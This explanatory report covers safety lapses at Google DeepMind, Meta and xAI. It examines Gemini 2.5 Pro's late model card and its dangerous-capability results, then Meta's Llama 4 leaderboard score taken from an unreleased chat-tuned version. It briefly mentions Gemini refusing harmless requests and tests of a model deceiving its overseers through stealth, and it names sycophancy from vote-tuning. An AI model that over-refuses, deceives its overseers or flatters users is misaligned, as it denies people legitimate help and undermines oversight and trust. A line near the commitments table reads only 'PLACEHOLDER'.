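# Documented safety lapses at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

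## Who owns the three developers and what they promised

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta built Llama, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. All three had publicly known safety lapses in 2025 and 2026. A lapse here means a documented failure to keep a public promise, describe a model accurately, or prevent a foreseeable harm.

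Six episodes drew the most attention. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report on it. In April Meta promoted Llama 4 with a ranking score from a version it had not released. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and that same week xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. In August journalists revealed internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt with children. Around the turn of the year Grok produced sexual images of real people at users' request.

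Critics have linked these lapses to ownership, since each developer belongs to a group with other large businesses to support. Whether ownership helps explain the lapses depends partly on who owned each developer at the time.

### Three corporate positions

DeepMind began in London in 2010 as an independent research company. Google bought it in 2014 and reorganised itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, a year later. In April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The merged laboratory supplies models to a business that earns most of its money from search advertising, rents out computing through Google Cloud and designs its own AI chips. The laboratory doesn't make its own public promises, and the international safety commitments of 2023 and 2024 are in Google's name.

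Meta's AI groups have always been part of the company. Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research laboratory in 2013. In 2023 it formed a generative AI product group, which built Llama 4. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, combined the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. Zuckerberg owns a small part of the shares but controls a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each.

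xAI has changed shape several times. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated duty to society as well as to its shareholders. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law obliged xAI to have an outsider assess its public benefit every year and to publish a report on it. xAI dropped the status in May 2024. Hardly anyone noticed until CNBC found the change in the state's records the following year, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. The yearly report would have covered the company's effect on society in general, so its loss did not remove any duty to publish safety tests of a particular model. Still, xAI gave up a legal duty to report in the same month in which it made its first international promise of transparency.

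On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter. Musk already controlled both companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its share sale, treats the deal as one between entities under common control. A holding company then owned both. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes that holding company as billions of dollars in debt and short of revenue, with much of the revenue it had coming from Musk's other businesses.

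During the Grok incidents of 2025, xAI had a sister business, X, but no corporate parent like Google DeepMind's. The holding company that owned them both had no older, richer business of its own to protect or draw on. SpaceX bought the group on 2 February 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexual images had already brought in regulators, so every Grok episode among the six began before SpaceX owned xAI.

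SpaceX presented the purchase as a step towards data centres in space, according to Tamsut's *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). SpaceX has many kinds of customers, including an xAI competitor. It supplies computing power to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's voting power at the time of its IPO filing in May 2026, and the company listed its shares in June. In July it renamed the AI unit SpaceXAI, as Gizmodo reported. In October, after President Trump had told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, Musk announced that the unit would become SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). All three names refer to the same developer, which was called xAI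 during the events of 2025.

### Model cards, safety frameworks and system prompts

Most of the arguments about the six cases turn on two kinds of document and one kind of setting.

A model card is a document that a developer publishes about a particular model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. A team of mostly Google researchers proposed the format in 2018 as a short sheet on where a model performs well and badly. Cards for the largest models have since grown to dozens or hundreds of pages. Some companies call the document a system card because people use a whole system, including its filters and tools, rather than the model alone. In cards for large models, safety researchers look first for the dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

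A safety framework is a company's standing policy on such dangers. It names the capabilities the company will test for, sets the level at which each becomes unacceptable without extra protection, and states what the company will do when a model reaches that level. The framework applies to all of the company's advanced models, including those it has yet to build. Outsiders need a model's card to check whether the company followed the framework for that model.

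The system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. It may specify the chatbot's name, its tone, or subjects to avoid. An operator can change it in minutes without retraining the model, and the change reaches every user at once, so an edit can quickly fix a fault or introduce one. This also makes model cards less useful, because tests run before release may no longer describe a chatbot whose instructions have since changed.

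### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The three companies did not all sign the same things.

| Text | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Signed all three chapters | Declined to sign | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

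On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Musk had announced xAI only nine days earlier. More companies joined in later rounds, but xAI did not.

The sixth [commitment]: PLACEHOLDER

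## Gemini 2.5 Pro was released before its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, ten months after signing the Seoul commitments. The company announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and published nothing that day about safety testing. It published the first model card 22 days later and the results of the dangerous-capability evaluations 12 days after that. Those results included a warning about cyberattacks.

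Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and eventually published fairly detailed results. Critics object that the public could use the model for weeks before the results came out, and that Google took five months to disclose which outsiders had tested the model.

### The first three weeks

Google released the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Anyone could use it for free from the first day, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Within days Google rolled the model out to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. TIME, which investigated the case that summer, quotes Google as explaining on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

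When reporters asked for the safety report, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because this was an "experimental" release. She said Google gives such models a limited release to collect feedback and improve them before the production launch. Google had already run the safety tests, she said, and would publish the card at that launch.

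*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) pointed out that Google had still not published the model card by 9 April. Nolan and Kahn had also asked whether UK AISI or the US AI Safety Institute had tested the model, but the spokesperson's statement did not answer the question. Google had given earlier Gemini models to UK AISI.

### The card of 16 April

On 16 April Google began offering the model under a new label, "Preview", and published a card for it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover and seven numbered pages, though press reports gave its length as six or eight. Much of it describes the model's design, training hardware and scores, including a table that compares Gemini with five rival models on twelve benchmarks.

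The safety pages list the kinds of test Google ran and give five results, each as a change since Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Violations of Google's content rules had fallen by 3.6 percentage points for text, 2.1 points across languages and 4.2 points for images. The tone of the model's refusals had improved by 5.7 points, and its ability to follow instructions while staying safe had improved by 12.6 points. Google didn't give the underlying rates, so the 3.6-point fall could have been from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused harmless requests and sounded "preachy".

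All five numbers concern everyday misbehaviour. Google said it had also tested for severe dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, under its Frontier Safety Framework, but it gave no results. It said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card does not mention testers from outside the company.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation" and saw in it a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report his two possible explanations in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished them but had a new policy of withholding the results until it opened the model to all its users.

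A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson said the company would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version generally available, and would publish one such report per model family. Bankston was also worried about having only one report per family, because a developer can retrain a model for coding or cybersecurity, and the specialised version may behave quite differently from the one in the report.

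Google's documents leave it unclear whether the company had finished testing the model before release. In the April card, Google listed the framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release", which supports Doshi's account. But on 2 April its spokesperson had mentioned only "development" and "assurance" evaluations, which Google treats in the card as separate from the framework's tests. When Google later revised the card, it removed "prior to release" from the sentence. That may have been ordinary editing, since by then the card covered two versions of the model. Neither version of the card gives dates for the tests.

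### The update of 28 April

Twelve days after publishing the first card on 16 April, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that contained the missing results. On 9 May it revised the text again to cover a newer version of the model, marking most of the additions as updates. The May revision, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is far more useful than the first card.

Google's framework sets an alert threshold well below the "critical capability level", the level at which a model needs extra protection. If a model crosses the threshold, Google has to prepare. Otherwise, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of testing will reach the critical level.

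| Danger | What Google found in the March model | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | More accurate and detailed answers than earlier models, but no consistent help past the main obstacles | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard tasks in a new test based on real attacks | Not reached, but alert threshold crossed |
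| Automating AI research | Average performance well below human experts, with a few attempts that beat the human reference solution | Not reached |
| Deceiving its overseers | Passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of awareness of its own situation | Not reached |

The cyberattack result was the most serious. A model reaches the critical level if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach that level, because it still failed most of the hard tasks, which Google considers representative of real attacks. But Google thought a revised model might reach it within a few months. It said it would test more often and speed up work on its protections.

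The framework allowed Google to release a model in this position. Still, users had the model for 34 days before Google published a finding that it considered important enough to change its testing schedule. In the revised card, Google explained that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. That prediction was right, but 2.5 came close enough to set off an alert, which weakens the earlier tests as an argument for waiting.

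The revision also changed the everyday safety results for the same March model. The improvement on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and the improvement in following instructions safely from 12.6 to 4.3, while the improvement on text grew from 3.6 to 7.0. Google had rewritten the tests between the two versions and warned readers not to compare the two sets of results. Still, readers of the first card had little other information, and some of its figures were replaced within a month.

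This version was the first to mention outside testers. Google wrote that it ran its weapons evaluations both internally and through "third party external testers", but said it was reporting only the internal results and did not name the testers. For chemistry, Google's own staff used multiple-choice questions but did not run the open-ended assessments that they ran for biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The outside testers did cover chemistry, so readers could not tell who had done the more searching part of that assessment or what they had found.

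The promised technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June. PauseAI reviewed the reports Google had published by then and found that none named the outside testers or stated whether any government had taken part.

### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. They came from more than ten parties and sat in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories.

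The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Hassabis to do three things:

- define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which government agencies and independent testers took part, and when.

PauseAI is a campaign group, and its volunteers had emailed members of parliament to ask for their support. Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations and had picked Google because it was close by; Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The parliamentarians had no law to appeal to. Peter Kyle, by then the minister responsible for technology, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies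 to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation.

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company also stood by its testing and reporting processes.

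After pressing for details, TIME learned that Google had shared the model with UK AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI had received it only after the public release on 25 March.

Google's statement was therefore accurate but incomplete. UK AISI did test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but too late for Google to fix any problems it found before release. Allowing time for such fixes is the main reason to give a body like UK AISI early access. Google did not tell TIME whether the other testers had the model before 25 March.

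### Which promises did Google break?

PauseAI accuses Google of breaking the spirit of paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, on assessing risks, and the letter of paragraph VIII, on outside involvement. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the commitments under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The late model card is the most obvious complaint, but the weakest as a breach of the companies' voluntary promises. The companies agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses, but set no deadline, and Google had reported on all of these by the end of April. The White House commitments of 2023 called for reports to include dangerous-capability evaluations, and the card of 16 April fell short of that standard. The passage that Nolan and Kahn quote has no deadline either, so Google can argue that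 it met the promise on 28 April. A safety report is worth much less once millions of people are already using the model, but the companies never explicitly promised to publish on the day of release.

In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. PauseAI bases its charge on the late report and on the first card, which did not mention outside testing. This argument is weak because the paragraph does not require the companies to publish. Google says it tested the model before release, and nobody has shown otherwise.

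PauseAI wrote its analysis before TIME's discovery about UK AISI, which would have strengthened its argument. Paragraph I says that assessments "should also consider" results from outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers or the company's home government. If UK AISI had no access before release, Google could not have considered its results when deciding to release the model. However, the words "as appropriate" leave the choice largely to the company. The text also defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, so the British institute had no special claim to see the model before release. Whether the American institute did is still unknown. The evidence suggests that Google fell short of the purpose of paragraph I, but does not prove that Google breached it.

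Google did better on paragraphs II and IV, which require companies to set thresholds for severe risk, monitor how close a model comes to them, and have a process for dealing with a model that reaches them. The April update gave the thresholds, where the model stood relative to each, and the start of a response plan. It also reported the cyberattack alert, which Google could have left out if it had wanted to hide bad news.

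Paragraph VII is a promise to be transparent with the public about all of this, except for information that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Google published nothing about how it had applied its framework to Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first three weeks, and no results for almost two weeks after that. It has not argued that the exception covered the delay. This paragraph also sets no deadline, so it is fair to say that Google complied late.

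The charge is strongest under Paragraph VIII, which says companies must "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no outsider took part, but leave little room for not answering. Google first acknowledged outside testers on 28 April, without saying whether any government was among them. It left direct questions on this point unanswered in April and answered only on 29 August, through a journalist.

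Google was in breach of paragraph VIII for five months, on any ordinary meaning of "explain". Google could argue that a general description is enough, because the paragraph does not require a company to name its testers or to give a new explanation for every model. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind says that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate". But that would be equally true of a company that showed every model to three governments and of one that never showed a model to anyone.

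### Is "experimental" a defence?

Doshi's argument has some merit. Developers learn from early users, and a card can go out of date quickly when the model is still changing. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro within six weeks and revised the model's card twice in less than a month. If "deployment" means the launch of a finished product, Google had not yet deployed the model in March, so its promise to assess risks before deployment did not yet require an assessment.

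The experimental label did not limit the release in any way that matters for safety. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people and wrote that it wanted to do so as fast as possible. A company that gives an unfinished model to a few hundred chosen testers can watch what they do and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack would have had the same model whatever its label. The Seoul text also has no exemption for experimental models. It applies to any highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its rivals.

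Google's documents further weaken the distinction. The benchmark scores in the April card for the "Preview" model came from the experimental version of 25 March. In a footnote to the May revision, Google said it would from then on call the "Preview" model "Experimental (03-25)". The footnote supports PauseAI's earlier description of the two as essentially the same model. Google was therefore able to publish a card for the experimental model before the production launch, which Doshi had described as the time for one.

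The signatories of the August letter wrote that a model is deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. One of them, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google had tested the model and found it below its critical levels. But the label doesn't justify withholding the results of tests that Google said it had already run. At most it excuses the lack of a final report. Google could have published a short provisional card on 25 March and corrected it later, which is roughly what it did from 16 April.

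### What Google did with later models

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025 and published the model card at the same time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) opens with a statement that it contains more information than earlier cards. Google also published a separate report on the model's dangerous-capability evaluations that month. It has since said that it normally puts the full results in a safety report and a summary in the card.

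Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, thought the Gemini 3 safety documents were better than those for 2.5 but could not understand why Google still left the outside testers unnamed in them. Google did name some of them in its launch announcement for Gemini 3, which mentioned early access for UK AISI and assessments by Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This was a change from the spring, when Google would not say whether UK AISI had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro at all.

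The table below covers six of Google's headline models, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Release | Model card or safety report | Outside testers named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Card 16 April 2025; dangerous-capability results 28 April | Not in the documents; some named to TIME in August |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card and safety report November 2025, card with the release | In the launch announcement, not in the safety documents |
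| Gemini 3.5 | May 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, vetted users only | Card updated 13 October 2026; safety report October 2026 | Report covers outside testing; names unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced 28 October 2026; general release 10 November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon did have a limited first release. Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google at first withheld the model from the public. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were cybersecurity specialists whom Google had vetted through what it calls the Fairwind Program. Doshi's defence would have been a good one if Google had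 released Gemini 2.5 Pro this way.

On 13 October, 13 days after that restricted release, Google published Dragan and Popa's (2026) post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list gives the same date for the Argon card but marks it as "updated", so an earlier version may have existed. Google's full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more extensive than anything the company published in 2025. It runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, whereas Google had given outside testers two sentences in the spring of 2025.

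It is unconfirmed whether Google published model cards for its two newest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, on the days of their general release. Google announced Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Neon followed eight days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). A version of Google's list of model cards whose newest entry dates from 5 November has no card for Carbon. The public could not yet use Carbon on that date, so the missing card does not repeat the lapse of March 2025.

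Google's reporting improved after Gemini 2.5 Pro, most clearly in the timing of the Gemini 3 Pro card and the amount of detail about dangerous capabilities. Bankston's fear about specialised versions has only partly come true. Google has published separate cards for variants such as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, and for smaller models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, though a separate card need not contain new dangerous-capability tests. Google has made slower progress on naming outside testers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the first flagship after the parliamentarians' letter, it named them in its publicity but not in the documents meant to record its testing.

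## Meta promoted Llama 4 with the score of an unreleased version

Eleven days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta released Scout and Maverick, the first two models of its Llama 4 family. In its announcement, Meta cited a score from LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. Critics objected because the score belonged to a version of Maverick that developers could not download.

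### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, types a question and gets two answers side by side. The site chooses the two models and hides their names until the visitor votes. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the first answer or the second, calling it a draw, or rejecting both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, describes hiding the names as an advantage because it prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation.

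The site turns the votes into ratings on the scale that chess players use, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. If the models have ratings A and B, the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

If the first model leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The model's chance of winning is then 1/1.56, or about 64%. The 400 is a convention from chess. According to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), Elo chose it so that a 200-point lead would mean roughly a 75% chance of winning. A 20-point lead gives only a 53% chance, though it can move a model several places up the table.

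At first the site adjusted the ratings after every vote, as in chess, so recent votes counted for more. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explains the move to a method called Bradley-Terry. This method uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that make the observed results most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The order of the votes no longer matters, because the method assumes that a model, unlike a chess player, stays the same. The rating therefore describes one fixed version of a model, and another version with a similar name could have a very different rating.

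### The score of 1417

Meta announced the models on Saturday 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second on the site, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The wording disclosed that the score came from an experimental version. But the ratio of performance to cost meant little, because it combined that version's performance with the cost of another. Testers soon noticed that the Maverick on LMArena was not the one they had downloaded. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that Meta had optimised the LMArena version for conversation and had not said that the results did not apply to the freely available version.

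LMArena responded within three days by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, including the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version was plainer and more concise.

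In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to change its policies and to add the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. The Decoder reported that this version ranked 32nd by 12 April.

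The drop of thirty places makes the difference between the two versions look somewhat larger than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many models on the site are only a few points apart, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. But these small gaps had also helped Meta when it advertised the higher score.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers would do with the open model. heise online called the answer somewhat evasive, but noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised entries. Meta had also included "Experimental" in the entry's name. It therefore had some basis for saying that it had followed the rules as written, but that does not explain why it used the result to promote a different version.

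Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions of standard tests, which could let it score well by remembering the answers. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had repeated the 1417 score in his launch statement, denied this and said Meta would never do it. The LMArena affair does not support this accusation, because visitors to the site write their own questions and Meta had no fixed list to train on.

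### Yann LeCun's account

Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, later gave the best-known account from inside the company. In January 2026, as he was leaving to start his own company, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

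If LeCun is right, the problem went beyond LMArena, and some other scores in Meta's announcement may also have come from versions that developers did not get. But he did not name specific tests in the quoted remarks. His account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can use different models for different tests without training any of them on the test questions.

LeCun knew Meta's leaders well, but Llama 4 came from the generative AI product group, not from the research laboratory he had founded. He also had reasons to be critical. In the same interview, he called his new boss "young" and "inexperienced" and described language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*). His account supports the charge that Meta presented its results misleadingly, but does not establish how many were affected.

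### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presented evidence that Meta had tried out many versions on LMArena before the launch. The researchers combined several datasets covering two million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site, which let them count the models that companies were testing under false names.

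Researchers found 27 private Meta models on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4 and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for images, for a total of 43. Google had ten, most of them versions of Gemini. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A company could test as many versions as the site had room for and publish only the scores it chose.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site favoured large companies in other ways. Models from Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data. On their busiest days, single models from these two companies appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Appearing more often gives a company more real user questions that it can use in training. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

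Many of the authors worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models on the site. They disclosed this and said they became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. They later presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the paper.

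| Point in dispute | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately | A few preferred companies, under an unstated policy | Any developer, if the site had capacity, under a policy published in March 2024 |
| Gain from testing many versions | 50 to 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then fading to zero |
| The same model entered twice, with scores 17 points apart | Shows that repeated entries give an advantage | Within normal statistical noise |
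| Open models' share of the data | 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, plus 8.9% for fully open-source ones | 40.9% for all open models |
| Training on data from the site | Raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% | The test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it does not show a gain on LMArena |

The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions, since the paper's two figures add up to 38.6%. LMArena is also right that a gain on a fixed test with an AI judge may not carry over to human voters. The dispute about private testing matters most for Llama 4, and part of it can be settled with simple statistics.

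### Why publishing the best of many scores inflates it

Every rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so chance affects it. Suppose a company enters ten identical models with a true rating of 1400, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. Most of the measured ratings will fall between 1390 and 1410. If the company picks one of the models at random, the expected score equals the true rating of 1400.

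If the company waits for the results and publishes only the highest, its expected score is about 1415. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean. With two entries the excess is 0.56 standard errors, and with 27 it is about 2.0. The extra points come entirely from choosing the luckiest measurement.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering one of Cohere's models, Aya-Vision-8B, on the site twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out in response that the margins of error overlapped, but this supports the paper's argument as much as LMArena's. The scores differed only by chance, and a company allowed to hide the lower one would have gained four places.

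LMArena's estimate of the size of the effect is more convincing than the paper's. For evenly matched models, 3,000 votes give a standard error of roughly 6 points. The best of fifty identical entries should therefore score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11. If the winner collects another 3,000 votes after release, the excess halves. The much larger gains in the paper's simulations depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

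Luck alone therefore cannot explain why one version of Maverick ranked second and another 32nd. Versions of a model can also differ in ways that voters care about. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena considers it a benefit that companies can use the site to find out which of their versions people prefer. That is a reasonable defence when the company releases the winner, but Meta advertised the score of its chat version and gave developers a different version.

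With 27 private models, Meta had far more opportunity than its competitors to choose which version to enter publicly. Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' scores, so the count does not show how Meta chose.

LMArena first replied that it published only the score of the model that a company released. Willison thought this avoided the main issue, because companies could still test dozens of versions and keep only the best. LMArena later said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after the release. This rule would probably have covered Llama 4. It corrects for versions that score well by luck, but only LMArena's separate demand for clear labelling addresses companies that advertise one version and release another.

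### Safety lapse or marketing lapse?

This can reasonably be called a marketing lapse rather than a safety lapse. LMArena measures which answers people like, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Nobody has shown that the inflated score injured anyone. Developers could try the downloadable Maverick themselves, and they discovered the difference within days. The episode damaged Meta's reputation.

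One reason to call this a safety lapse is that a score from another version poorly fulfills the Seoul promise to report models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Another is that the same practice would do far more damage in a safety report. Thousands of people could compare the two versions of Maverick, but outsiders can rarely repeat a company's tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, so they have to trust that the company tested the model it released.

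Tuning a chatbot for votes rewards whatever pleases voters, which can include flattery and agreement with their mistakes. AI researchers call this sycophancy and treat it as a safety problem. In this case, though, LMArena's evidence is about length, formatting and emoji, and developers did not receive the tuned version.

The episode amounted to misleading advertising, and it gave people a reason to doubt Meta's other claims about its models. Those doubts mattered more because Meta had published so little about Llama 4's safety.

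### What Meta published about Llama 4's safety

In the safeguards section of its launch post, Meta said it had filtered the training data and tested the models with human and automated attacks. It described a new tool called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Testing), which imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. It also offered developers separate, optional programs for filtering harmful requests and answers. Because developers could download the model itself, Meta could not add protections to their copies later.

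The only test results in that section concern political bias. Meta wrote that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean about as often as Grok. Meta gave no figures there for weapons, cyberattacks or child safety.

ConductAtlas, which catalogues technology companies' policies, quotes a passage from the model card in which Meta describes regular adversarial testing with help from outside specialists. Meta listed three critical areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyberattacks. So Meta claimed to have tested for severe dangers, but the passage does not include the results.

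Meta had also published a safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February, two months before the launch, to carry out the Seoul commitments (Meta, 2025). It set three levels of risk for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Meta would release moderate-risk models, hold back high-risk models until safeguards reduced the risk, and stop developing critical-risk models if it could not reduce the risk.

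The launch post does not mention this framework, and it is unconfirmed whether Meta assigned Llama 4 one of the three levels. The framework did not require Meta to publish the level and set no fixed list of tests, so the omission does not prove that Meta skipped the process.

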